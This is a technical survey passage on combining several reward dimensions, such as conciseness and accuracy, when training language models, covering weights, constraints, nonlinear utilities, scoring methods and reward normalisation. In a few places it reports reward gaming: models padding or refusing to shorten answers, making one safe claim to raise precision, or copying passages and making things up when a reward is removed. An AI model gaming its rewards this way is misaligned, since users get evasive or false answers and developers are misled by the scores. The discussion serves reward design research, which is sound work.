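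The KL penalty has the same effect on a language model, and it also means the model still answers D some of the time. If the reference model gives A, B, C and D equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy can give D up to about 28% of the time, depending on the weights. With β = 0.01, the limit is about 8%. D is never the most likely answer, and stronger optimization makes it rarer.

The objection to the coin toss is that a reader sees one answer, not an average. Suppose a reader needs an accuracy of at least 0.82 and a conciseness of at least 0.3. D always meets both standards. Because B is not accurate enough and C is too long, the coin toss always fails this reader, even though its average scores pass.

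Randomness can be objectionable in itself. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where tossing a coin may be inappropriate. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds that random decisions are hard to reproduce, explain and account for. Language models usually sample tokens at random anyway, so for them it matters more whether the user cares about each answer or about the average over many answers.

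### Utility of averages and average utility

Let f be a utility function, which turns a list of scores into one number for how much the user likes it. A developer can apply f to a policy's average scores or to the scores of each answer:

Utility of the averages: f(Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y))

Average utility: Σ_y π(y | x) · f(r(x, y))

Suppose a user judges by the lower of the two scores. The coin toss between A and C has average scores of 0.55 and 0.675, so the utility of its averages is 0.55. The lower score is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for C, so the average utility of the coin toss is 0.3.

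The two quantities are equal for every policy only if f is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. If they are equal for every coin toss between two score vectors, f must change at a constant rate along the line between them, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this along every line.

The choice between them depends on what the scores measure. Someone who reads a hundred answers a week might reasonably care about average length, because time saved on a short answer offsets extra time spent on a long one. But a correct dose in one answer doesn't offset a wrong dose in another. The same distinction applies to the earlier example of commuters with a monthly travel budget or a fixed time of arrival.

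Average utility is easy to train for when a model gives a single answer. The number f(r(x, y)) is an ordinary reward, so the usual methods and the formula for the best penalised policy apply with f(r) in place of the weighted reward. For the reader who needs both standards, the reward could be 1 for an answer that meets both and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1 and all four answers equally likely under the reference model, the trained model then gives D more than 99.9% of the time.

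A utility that depends on average scores cannot, in general, be replaced by a fixed score for each answer. For example, a user may want the lower of the two average scores to be as high as possible. That lower average is 0.4 if the model always gives A and 0.6 if it always gives B. If the model gives A two times in seven and B otherwise, both averages are 0.686. With a fixed score for each answer, no mixture could average higher than the better of A and B.

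Weights can still help to find this mixture. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) solves such problems by searching for the weights at which the best achievable weighted value is lowest. This value is convex in the weights, which makes the search manageable. In the egg example, its lowest point is at u = 4/7, where it is also 0.686. But A and B tie there, so the weights alone do not determine how often to give each. Some decoding methods optimize a similar worst-case objective without retraining the model.

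### Minimum standards

A common preference is to require a minimum on one dimension and then maximize another. For example, the rule "accuracy of at least 0.8, then the shortest answer" selects B for the egg question. A weighted sum also selects B if u is between 0.273 and 0.571.

Now suppose the same user asks how long cooked rice keeps. The model can give a short answer that scores 0.95 on conciseness and 0.75 on accuracy, or a longer one that scores 0.3 and 0.82. The rule selects the longer answer, but a weighted sum does so only if

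0.3u + 0.82(1 − u) > 0.95u + 0.75(1 − u)

which requires u to be below 0.097. No single weight vector follows the rule on both questions. With u = 0.4, the model gives B for the eggs but an answer below the standard for the rice. With u = 0.05, it meets the standard on both questions but gives C for the eggs, which is much longer than necessary. Weights that vary with the prompt could follow the rule.

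A nonlinear reward can also express this preference. Suppose the reward is the conciseness score, minus 1 if accuracy is below 0.8. The egg answers A, B, C and D then get −0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the rice answers get −0.05 and 0.3. The preferred answer has the highest reward on each question.

Under a KL penalty, the trained model can still violate the standard. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two rice answers equally often, the trained model gives the inaccurate one about 3% of the time. A larger deduction makes this rarer. The rule also magnifies small scoring errors near the threshold. If a reward model scores an answer 0.81 instead of 0.79, the answer's reward changes by a full point.

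### Turning a constraint into a weight

A minimum standard is easier to combine with weights if it applies to averages. Suppose the user asks the egg question and the rice question equally often and wants the highest average conciseness, subject to an average accuracy of at least 0.8. The standard method is to add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as the price of accuracy in units of conciseness:

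average conciseness + λ · (average accuracy − 0.8)

For a fixed λ, this is a weighted sum with weights in the ratio 1 to λ, plus a constant.

In this example, the best policy always gives the short rice answer. For the eggs, it gives B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time. Average accuracy is then 0.85 for the eggs and 0.75 for the rice, or exactly 0.8 overall. Moving from B to C lowers conciseness by 0.4 and raises accuracy by 0.15, so λ is 0.4/0.15, or about 2.67, which corresponds to u = 3/11.

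The policy meets the average accuracy constraint even though its answer about rice always scores below 0.8. It is less accurate where accuracy would reduce conciseness the most, and makes up for this with more accurate answers to other questions. An average constraint is therefore not enough for a user who needs every answer to score at least 0.8.

Knowing λ is also not quite enough to find the policy, because B and C tie at u = 3/11. Always giving B lowers average accuracy to 0.775, which breaks the constraint, while always giving C makes responses longer than necessary. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that this problem is general: a constrained Markov decision process may have only randomised optimal policies, whereas an ordinary one always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. Folding the constraint into the reward with the right multiplier therefore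 leaves other optimal policies that may violate the constraint.

The blog post suggests adjusting the multiplier and the policy together, raising the multiplier when the policy falls short and lowering it when the policy does better than required. In a simulation with two actions, the policy settled at the right mixture when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the two extremes when the multiplier changed more slowly. According to the post, nearly all the papers that used two speeds had made the policy the faster one.

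With a KL penalty, the ties disappear, and a constraint on averages corresponds to a specific weight. *MAP* (Wang, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. The user sets a minimum average c_k for each dimension, and the method searches for the policy closest to the reference model, in KL divergence, that meets all of these minimums. The solution has the same form as the best penalised policy for a weighted reward, with a list of multipliers λ in place of w/β. The right multipliers maximise a strictly concave function, so they are unique, and a developer can estimate them from a sample of the reference model's answers before training.

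In the egg example, suppose the reference model gives all four answers equally often and the user asks for an average accuracy of 0.8. The multiplier on accuracy is then about 1.3, and the policy gives A, B, C and D about 15%, 26%, 31% and 28% of the time. The average meets the target, but about 15% of readers still get A, which has an accuracy of 0.4.

Whatever averages a reward function achieves, some weighted sum does at least as well on every dimension, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. A user who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by using weights, provided someone can find the right ones. Wang and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that weighted sums reach every set of averages that any other reward function can reach, but this is too strong as stated. If accuracy is the only dimension, a reward that punishes accuracy pushes average accuracy below the reference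 model's, which no non-negative weight can do.

### Constraints in trained language models

Wang and colleagues tested their method on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on six dimensions. Since reward scores have no natural units, they set the targets as percentiles of the original model's scores. They aimed to raise humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to the 50th, 60th, 70th or 80th percentile while keeping diversity, coherence and fluency the same. The calculation showed in advance that OPT-1.3B could not reach the 80th percentile on all three at once, though the larger Llama2-7B-chat could.

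The multipliers show how hard it would be to guess such weights. Dividing each set by its total gives weights that sum to 1, and humour's weight is about 0.8 for the 50th, 60th and 70th percentiles. This weight depends on the units of the humour score, so it doesn't mean that the user cares mostly about humour. The total rises from about 3 to 16 as the targets rise, which is equivalent to cutting β from 0.32 to 0.06. Raising the targets therefore weakens the KL penalty much more than it changes the priorities.

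The researchers applied the multipliers in two ways. In the first, they drew several answers from the original model and chose among them at random, favouring those with a high weighted reward. In the second, they fine-tuned the model with PPO. The table gives the average scores for the 70th-percentile targets.

| Model | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.07 | −1.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
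| Choosing among answers | 2.49 | −1.29 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.17 | −2.28 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning made the model less helpful and much less coherent, although the targets ruled out both. The theory describes the ideal policy for the multipliers, but PPO did not reach it.

Another experiment used only helpfulness and harmlessness, with targets drawn at random from above the original model's levels. Models fine-tuned with these targets improved on both dimensions in only 52% of cases, though this was better than the 35% for models trained with random weights. When the targets were used to choose among answers instead, the figure was 55%, compared with 21% for random weights.

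*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOPO, a method that works directly from comparisons between answers and needs no separate reward model. MOPO maximises how often people would prefer the model's answers on a primary dimension, subject to a minimum on each of the others. Each minimum has a multiplier, or weight, that rises when the model falls short of it. Estimates from limited data can make a model look safer than it is, so MOPO applies each minimum to a deliberately low estimate of the score.

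In the practical version, the algorithm regularly resets each minimum to a fraction of the level that a recent version of the model achieved, because the researchers say the right minimums are unknown in practice. It also replaces the reference model with that recent version. This keeps training stable, but a minimum that is always a fraction of the last level could, in principle, fall step by step. A developer with a firm requirement would need to keep the minimum fixed.

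MOPO generally matched or beat the alternatives on five language models. With three dimensions on Zephyr-7b-beta, it scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. PARM, which takes the user's weights as input, scored lower on helpfulness (0.31) and humour (0.17) but higher on harmlessness (0.23). A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on helpfulness, −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness.

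Agnihotri and colleagues also constrained the mean length of answers to a range. The mean fell within the range in every case, and helpfulness improved. Individual answers can still be too long or too short, so a developer with a hard limit on length would need to apply it to each answer.

### The Tchebycheff function

The Tchebycheff function is a standard nonlinear utility that can select unsupported points. It measures how far the scores v fall short of an ideal point p, and mostly counts the largest weighted shortfall:

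ψ(v) = −max_k w_k |p_k − v_k| − ε Σ_k w_k |p_k − v_k|

The second term, with a very small ε, ensures that a gain on any dimension improves the score. Let the ideal point be (1, 1), with weights of 0.2 on conciseness and 0.8 on accuracy. D falls short by 0.6 on conciseness and 0.15 on accuracy, so both weighted shortfalls are 0.12. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.16 for B and C and 0.48 for A, so D is the best answer. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof that, for each point on the Pareto front, there are weights that make it the best under this function.

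These weights mean something different from those in a weighted sum, which would give C to a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The Tchebycheff function's result also depends on whether it is applied to each answer's scores or to average scores. If it is applied to each answer, the coin toss between B and C has an average utility of about −0.16, well below D's −0.12. Applying it to the coin toss's average scores gives about −0.12, slightly better than D.

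Another difficulty arises when rewards come at several steps. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a policy earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, with an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights, ε = 0.01 and no discounting. The total reward equals the ideal point, so its utility is 0. Applying the utility function at each step instead gives −1.515 twice, or −3.03 in total. Standard methods require the utilities of the steps to add up to the utility of the total reward, and here they do not.

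When a conversation is scored after every reply, the best next reply can depend on the scores already earned. This problem does not arise when a single answer receives all its scores at the end. Suppose a user judges a conversation by the lower of its two total scores, and the next reply can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the totals so far are (3, 3), the reply worth (4, 4) is better because it brings the lower total to 7 instead of 3. If they are (5, 0), the reply worth (0, 5) is better because it brings the lower total to 5 instead of 4. A language model's input includes the earlier conversation, but the training method must also take the earlier scores into account.

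In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) handle nonlinear preferences by making the expected future utility depend on the time and the reward accumulated so far. They maximise the average utility of whole sequences, called the expected scalarized return. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a version of the Tchebycheff function to explore different trade-offs, with a guarantee on how much data this takes. The guarantee covers Pareto-stationary policies, which no small change can improve on every objective at once, though a larger change might.

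### A library of utility functions

Most users could not write down a utility function, so *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) prepares a library of them. Each function is a small neural network, built so that a higher score never lowers the utility and trained to differ from the others. The method labels each example answer with the function that ranks it highest relative to other answers, then fine-tunes a language model to produce that answer when the prompt contains the label. A new user can score a few example answers, and the system selects the function whose values are closest to those scores.

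The method is designed to maximize average utility, so it can in principle serve someone who wants D every time. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the model gives the best possible answers for each label, but training the model to imitate labelled examples does not ensure this.

In a user study, 12 people compared UC-MOA's answers to five prompts with those of RiC, a method that puts numerical score targets in the prompt. They preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes. The reported significance test assumes the votes are independent, but each person voted five times and everyone saw the same five pairs of answers. The two methods also differ in how they tell the model what the user wants, so the result doesn't show that nonlinear utilities caused the preference. UC-MOA also used less compute, taking 11.3 GPU hours on one task, compared with 20.3 for RiC and 726.5 for training a separate model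 for each of ten weightings.

### Is a single reward enough?

A dispute about whether a single number can represent any goal underlies these methods. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that it can, as long as the aim is to maximise the number's expected total. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that one scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases. Vamplew, who co-wrote the survey by Roijers and colleagues, contested this with others in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, looks for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

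For language models, the answer depends on the preference.

| What the user wants | Can fixed weights express it? | Can one score per answer express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same trade-off at every level | Yes | Yes |
| Every answer accurate enough, then short | No | Yes, with a large deduction for failing |
| Average accuracy high enough, then short | Yes with a KL penalty, otherwise only up to ties | The same |
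| The lower average score as high as possible | Yes with a KL penalty, otherwise only up to ties | The same |
| A balance between total scores over a conversation | No | No, but one score for the whole conversation can |

Silver and colleagues are right about a user who judges each answer separately, because any utility function gives each answer one number. Their position is weaker for preferences about averages. The weight that enforces an average comes from solving the whole problem and does not describe the user, since it depends on the questions, the reference model and β. If the user in the earlier example stopped asking about rice, B alone would meet the average, and λ would no longer have to be 2.67.

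Even where a single score exists, the developer may not know it before training, like the transport planner whose pollution prices change daily.

RLHF does not quite fit the reward hypothesis, because the KL penalty depends on both the answer and how often the policy gives it. The optimal policy under this penalty is generally random, whereas maximizing a fixed reward alone never requires randomness.

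## Choosing and scoring the preference dimensions

The scores for the egg answers so far were invented. A developer needs a procedure for scoring any answer, and must first decide which qualities to score.

### Which qualities to include

A quality works as a preference dimension if people or programs can score it on its own, some users would give up something else for it, and no other dimension already measures it.

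A developer can easily count a quality twice by accident. Suppose a developer adds "brevity" to conciseness and accuracy, and the brevity and conciseness scores always agree. A user who weights all three dimensions equally then puts two thirds of the weight on length. That is above the threshold of 4/7, so the user gets A instead of B. Real overlaps are usually partial, as between honesty and truthfulness, and produce a high correlation between the two scores across answers to the same prompt. A strong negative correlation is not a reason to drop a dimension, because it indicates a trade-off that users can settle with the weights.

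Scoring qualities separately can also make the scores more reliable. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark specific faults in answers and, separately, pick the better of two answers overall. The annotators agreed with each other more about the faults than about which answer was better. A reward model for completeness picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while one for overall preference matched the annotators in only 57.2%.

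A quality that every user wants to the same degree doesn't need a weight. Hardly anyone would give up food safety for a shorter answer, for example, so food safety works better as a minimum standard.

### Scoring conciseness

A token count is the easiest score to compute. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave each answer to a maths problem a length score of 1 if it had at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. A cutoff like this gives the same score to all answers on the same side of it. With a limit of 50 words, A and B would both score 1 on conciseness, so A would lose its only advantage and B would dominate it.

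A score relative to a reference answer adapts to the question. If L is the length of the answer and L_ref the length of the reference, one such score is

conciseness = min(1, L_ref / L)

With a ten-word reference for the egg question, A (6 words) scores 1 and B (14 words) scores 0.71. A question that needs an essay would have a longer reference, so a 300-word answer to it could also score 1. But someone has to supply the references, and a padded reference makes padded answers look concise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ShorterBetter, which avoids this by comparing each answer with the shortest correct one the model produced for the same prompt.

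A judge model can score conciseness from a written rubric, such as the 0-to-10 scale for filler and repetition that He and colleagues used. Unlike a token count, this score can distinguish a long answer with no wasted words from a padded one.

A model can game a length score by giving empty answers, or refusals, which are nearly as short. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) checks for this in a vision-language model trained on data chosen to make it concise. Between 98% and 100% of the model's length advantage came from shorter replies to questions it answered, and at most 1.8% came from changes in how often it refused.

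### Scoring factual accuracy

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer loses information. The usual method is to split the answer into claims with one piece of information each and check every claim against a source. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three programs that do this, including their own, BAFE, using 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim.

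| Program | Source for each claim | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google Search, five queries | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google query if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it rejects true claims that are missing from the one page it checks. For example, an actor's page may not name the director of a film he appeared in.

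These programs are expensive to use as rewards. If a training step sampled 16 long answers to each of 512 questions, BAFE would cost about $550 per step at those prices. A reward model is cheaper but less reliable. The one Wu and colleagues trained to find factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

Once each claim has a verdict, the simplest score is precision, the share of claims that the sources support. Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, which coverage measures, for example as the number of supported claims divided by the number the reader wants, up to a maximum of 1. Precision P and coverage R are often combined using the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The next table assumes the reader wants four facts about boiling eggs and that C makes ten claims, one of them false.

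| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The combined score ranks the answers in the same order as the invented accuracy scores. With precision alone, A would score at least as high on accuracy as the others. A is also the shortest answer, so every user who puts any weight on conciseness would get it. A developer who chose precision as the accuracy score would therefore unintentionally remove the conflict between the two users.

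Precision is also the easier score to game, because a model can make one safe claim and stop. Coverage instead rewards a model for including everything it knows. If the score only counts true statements, four facts about hens count as much as four facts about boiling times. SAFE filters out irrelevant claims, but Zhao and colleagues removed this step from BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in ordinary answers, and because earlier research had found that the filter discards relevant facts. Removing it is reasonable for measuring a finished model, but a model in training adapts to the score, so irrelevant claims could become common if they raise it.

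Another option is a judge that passes or fails the whole answer. The judge in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) fails an answer for any factual error, but also for vagueness or missing critical facts, so an answer can't pass just by making one safe claim. The drawback is that an answer with one error gets the same score as an answer with ten.

A developer can also check afterwards whether a gain in accuracy came from saying less. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a text generation method that lowered the rate of unsupported claims while changing answer length by at most 0.5% and the number of claims by between −9.7% and +4.2%.

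### Are shorter answers less accurate?

Longer answers have slightly lower precision. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The 500-word biographies still contain far more correct claims than the 100-word ones, nearly five times as many if both have the same number of claims per word.

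The researchers tested three explanations for the drop and found support for one, that precision falls when the model has to write more about a single topic. In one comparison, precision was 86.0% for 400 words on one topic and 88.3% when the model split the 400 words between two. The likely cause is that the model runs out of well-learned facts and fills the space with doubtful ones. Early mistakes did not seem to cause later ones, since the rest of the biography was 91.2% precise after a false first sentence and 90.8% after the original. Length itself did not seem to be the problem either, since the precision of a section on someone's career barely changed when a longer section preceded it.

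Short answers can also be worse when they have to reject a false premise, as in the tests by Le Jeune and colleagues, which drew some questions from satirical websites.

The results for reasoning models are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition, 71% to 92% of the original answers had been over the limit, and accuracy fell for all three models after training. On Olympiad Bench, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose for all three. Because the training rewarded correct answers as well as short ones, these results may understate how much accuracy is lost by shortening answers.

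Instructions to be brief make comparisons between models uneven because some models shorten their answers much more than others. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%.

Developers can't assume that length and accuracy trade off at a fixed rate. Cutting doubtful details can raise precision but lower coverage, and cutting the reasoning can lead to a wrong answer.

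### An early system with separate rewards

Wu and colleagues built their system, Fine-Grained RLHF, in 2023. They trained T5-large, a small model even then, to answer ambiguous questions using passages of text. It received three rewards at different points in the answer:

- **Relevance**, after each part of a sentence: +1 if a reward model found nothing irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and −1 otherwise.
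- **Factuality**, after each sentence: +1 if a second reward model found no error, and −1 otherwise.
- **Completeness**, once at the end: a score from a third reward model, which had learned from comparisons between answers.

Annotators didn't have to check text for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant, so one fault did not count twice. The weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. When annotators compared the new model with one trained on overall preferences, they preferred the new model's answers 30.5% of the time and the other model's 24.5%. The rest were ties.

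The researchers also removed each reward in turn. The table gives the share of segments that the reward models passed, the average completeness score and the average length.

| Rewards in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 78 |
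| No completeness | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 94 |

Each reward limited a way of gaming the others. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, which raised its completeness score. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

When each segment gets its own reward, the total also depends on the number of segments. Before this training, about 74% of sentences passed the factuality check, so the average sentence earned 0.47 before weighting, and adding a sentence usually raised the total. Only 51% of the shorter segments passed the relevance check, so adding one raised the total very little. This may partly explain why the factuality reward lengthened answers.

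Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with the other weights fixed, increased the average length from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences that passed the factuality check from 76% to 86%. The longer answers were more factual, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. But T5-large had passages to copy from, while GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training.

### Users who want long answers

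Because the weights cannot be negative, a user who wants long answers needs a second, opposed dimension. If r_s is the conciseness score, let the score for length be 1 − r_s. With weights w_s on shortness, w_l on length and w_a on accuracy, the weighted reward is

w_s r_s + w_l (1 − r_s) + w_a r_a = (w_s − w_l) r_s + w_a r_a + w_l

The last term is the same for every answer, so the two opposed dimensions are equivalent to one dimension with weight w_s − w_l, which can be negative. If a user puts weight on both, the weights at least partly cancel each other. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, only the 0.2 on accuracy is left to counter the KL penalty.

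With the extra dimension, Pareto dominance also rules out far fewer answers. If two answers differ in length, each is better on one of the length scores, so neither can dominate the other. A rambling, inaccurate paragraph stays on the Pareto front if it is the longest answer available.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, use a signed weight instead. In their method, Directional Preference Alignment, a preference is a direction, written as a vector v whose squared entries sum to 1. The direction (0.8, −0.6), for example, stands for

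0.8 · helpfulness − 0.6 · verbosity

Signed weights need a rule like this because they cannot always be scaled to sum to 1. The weights 0.5 and −0.5 sum to 0, and multiplying them by any number leaves the sum at 0.

The user's direction goes into the model's instructions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model with the direction (0.8, −0.6) summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in 140 characters, while a model trained in the standard way used 869.

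The researchers trained Mistral-7B on directions from (1, 0), which is helpfulness alone, to (0.71, −0.71). They left out positive weights on verbosity because the two scores correlate, so training for helpfulness already makes answers longer. This is sensible for most users, but it leaves no suitable direction for someone who wants longer answers than helpfulness alone produces, even though signed weights could represent that preference.

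Ignoring signs, the weights in a direction can also add up to more than 1, the total for a point on the simplex. For example, 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4, which would make the rewards count 1.4 times as much against a KL penalty. This doesn't affect Directional Preference Alignment because it samples 16 answers for a direction and trains on the best one, which depends only on how the answers rank.

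The trained model had better trade-offs than the standard one according to the researchers' own reward model, but it was only competitive on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo was the judge. The researchers suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo score responses differently. If so, a model trained to fit one closely may not score well on the other.

### Units and effective weights

Suppose conciseness is scored from 0 to 100, while accuracy is still scored from 0 to 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, A now scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 45.2, and B scores 30.4. The user asked for an equal balance and should get B, but gets A.

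In general, changing the units turns each score r_k into a_k r_k + b_k, where a_k is positive. The weighted reward becomes

Σ_k w_k a_k r_k + Σ_k w_k b_k

The first sum ranks answers as the original scores would with the effective weights

w′_k = w_k a_k / Σ_j w_j a_j

In the example, a is 100 for conciseness and 1 for accuracy, so the effective weights are 50/50.5 and 0.5/50.5, or about 0.99 and 0.01. Dividing each weight by its a_k before training undoes the change.

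The new units also weaken the KL penalty. The denominator, 50.5, multiplies the whole reward, so β = 0.1 has the same effect as a β of about 0.002 on the original scale. The model would move much further from the reference model than the developer intended, and nearly all of that movement would be towards shorter answers.

The offsets b_k add the same amount to every answer's score, so they don't change the ranking, and they cancel in the formula for the best penalised policy. This holds only if each offset is added once per answer. With rewards for each sentence, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, adding 1 to every sentence's score would give the model an extra point for each sentence it writes.

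For a token count, a_k is easy to find, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural unit, because its score differences reflect how consistently people vote, not how much they care. If 90% of raters say that A is more concise than B, and 60% say that B is more accurate than A, the Bradley-Terry score differences are 2.20 and 0.41. With equal weights, the difference in conciseness counts over five times as much as the difference in accuracy, perhaps only because length is easier to judge. If the raters are unanimous, training can keep increasing the difference, so its size depends on when training stops.

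*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that replaces the scores with ranks. This removes the units, but a tiny difference between two answers next to each other in the ranking then counts as much as a huge one.

Putting every score on the same range, as Wang and colleagues did with a scale from 0 to 100, helps, but some scores can still vary much more than others. If most answers score between 85 and 90 on accuracy but anywhere from 10 to 90 on conciseness, conciseness still determines nearly every comparison. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, describes this effect in GRPO, where a reward that varies a lot can dominate even when the others have substantial weights.

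### Normalising each score or the sum

GRPO adds up the weighted scores and then normalises the total within a group of answers to the same prompt. In GDPO, the alternative from Liu and colleagues, the order is reversed. Each score is first normalised on its own, and the weights come afterwards:

z_k(y) = (r_k(y) − mean_k) / std_k

advantage(y) = Σ_k w_k z_k(y)

The mean and standard deviation are those of score k within the group. A final step normalises the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they do not grow as dimensions are added.

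In a group containing A, B and C once each, their normalised conciseness scores are 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28 respectively, and their normalised accuracy scores are −1.36, 0.36 and 1.01. These values are the same whether conciseness is scored out of 1 or out of 100. With equal weights, the advantages before the last step are −0.10, 0.24 and −0.14, so B ranks first on either scale.

Liu and colleagues address a different problem. GRPO can give two groups of answers the same advantages even when the reward differences within them are unequal. In their example, each group has two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. The second answer earns one reward in the first group and both in the second group. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the difference is larger in the second group. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second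 group.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that normalising the sum also has an odd effect when the rewards conflict. In the egg example with equal weights, gains in accuracy nearly cancel losses in conciseness, so the weighted rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Dividing by it makes every difference about 19 times larger, including differences caused by scoring errors.

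The table gives some of Liu and colleagues' results. The tool-calling training rewards correct calls and correct format, and the maths training rewards correct answers and staying under 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
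| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO kept more answers under the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so its advantage on length is clearer than its advantage on accuracy. In a coding experiment with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not work on the tool-calling task, where the model scored 0% for format.

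He and colleagues later ran their own comparison of the two methods. GDPO scored higher on summaries, with 9.10 against 8.71 out of 10 for quality and 9.70 against 9.49 for conciseness. On tool calling, it scored higher with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but slightly lower with a 3-billion-parameter one, at 35.6% against 36.3%.

GDPO doesn't preserve a user's fixed weights. It divides each weight by the standard deviation of that score in the group, so the trade-off between conciseness and accuracy changes from prompt to prompt. For example, if two answers score 0.9 and 0.2 on conciseness, and 0.80 and 0.81 on accuracy, a user with u = 0.4 clearly prefers the first, which is much shorter and almost as accurate. After separate normalisation, each score becomes 1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. The first answer then gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the second gets 0.2, so training favours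 the long answer because it is 0.01 more accurate. He and colleagues describe the same effect late in training, when a model has nearly mastered one reward and the remaining differences in that reward are only noise.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that normalising the sum cannot distinguish answers with the same weighted reward, while normalising each score generally can. It presents this as a benefit of normalising each score. But if the weights describe the user correctly, the user is indifferent between such answers. At u = 4/7, A and B have the same weighted reward, yet GDPO gives B an advantage of 0.22 and A an advantage of 0.08. The extra information may help training, but it doesn't come from the user's preferences.

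*CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects the normalisation for correlations between rewards. When applied on top of GDPO, however, the correction multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it cannot restore the user's exchange rate. A simpler solution is to measure each score's standard deviation once, over the reference model's answers to many prompts, and divide the score by that fixed value throughout training. The units then cancel, and the exchange rate stays the same for every prompt.

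### When one score is easier to raise

Even when scores are comparable, a weight may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. In the maths experiments, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the length limit. The number increased clearly on AIME only when the weight was 0.25.

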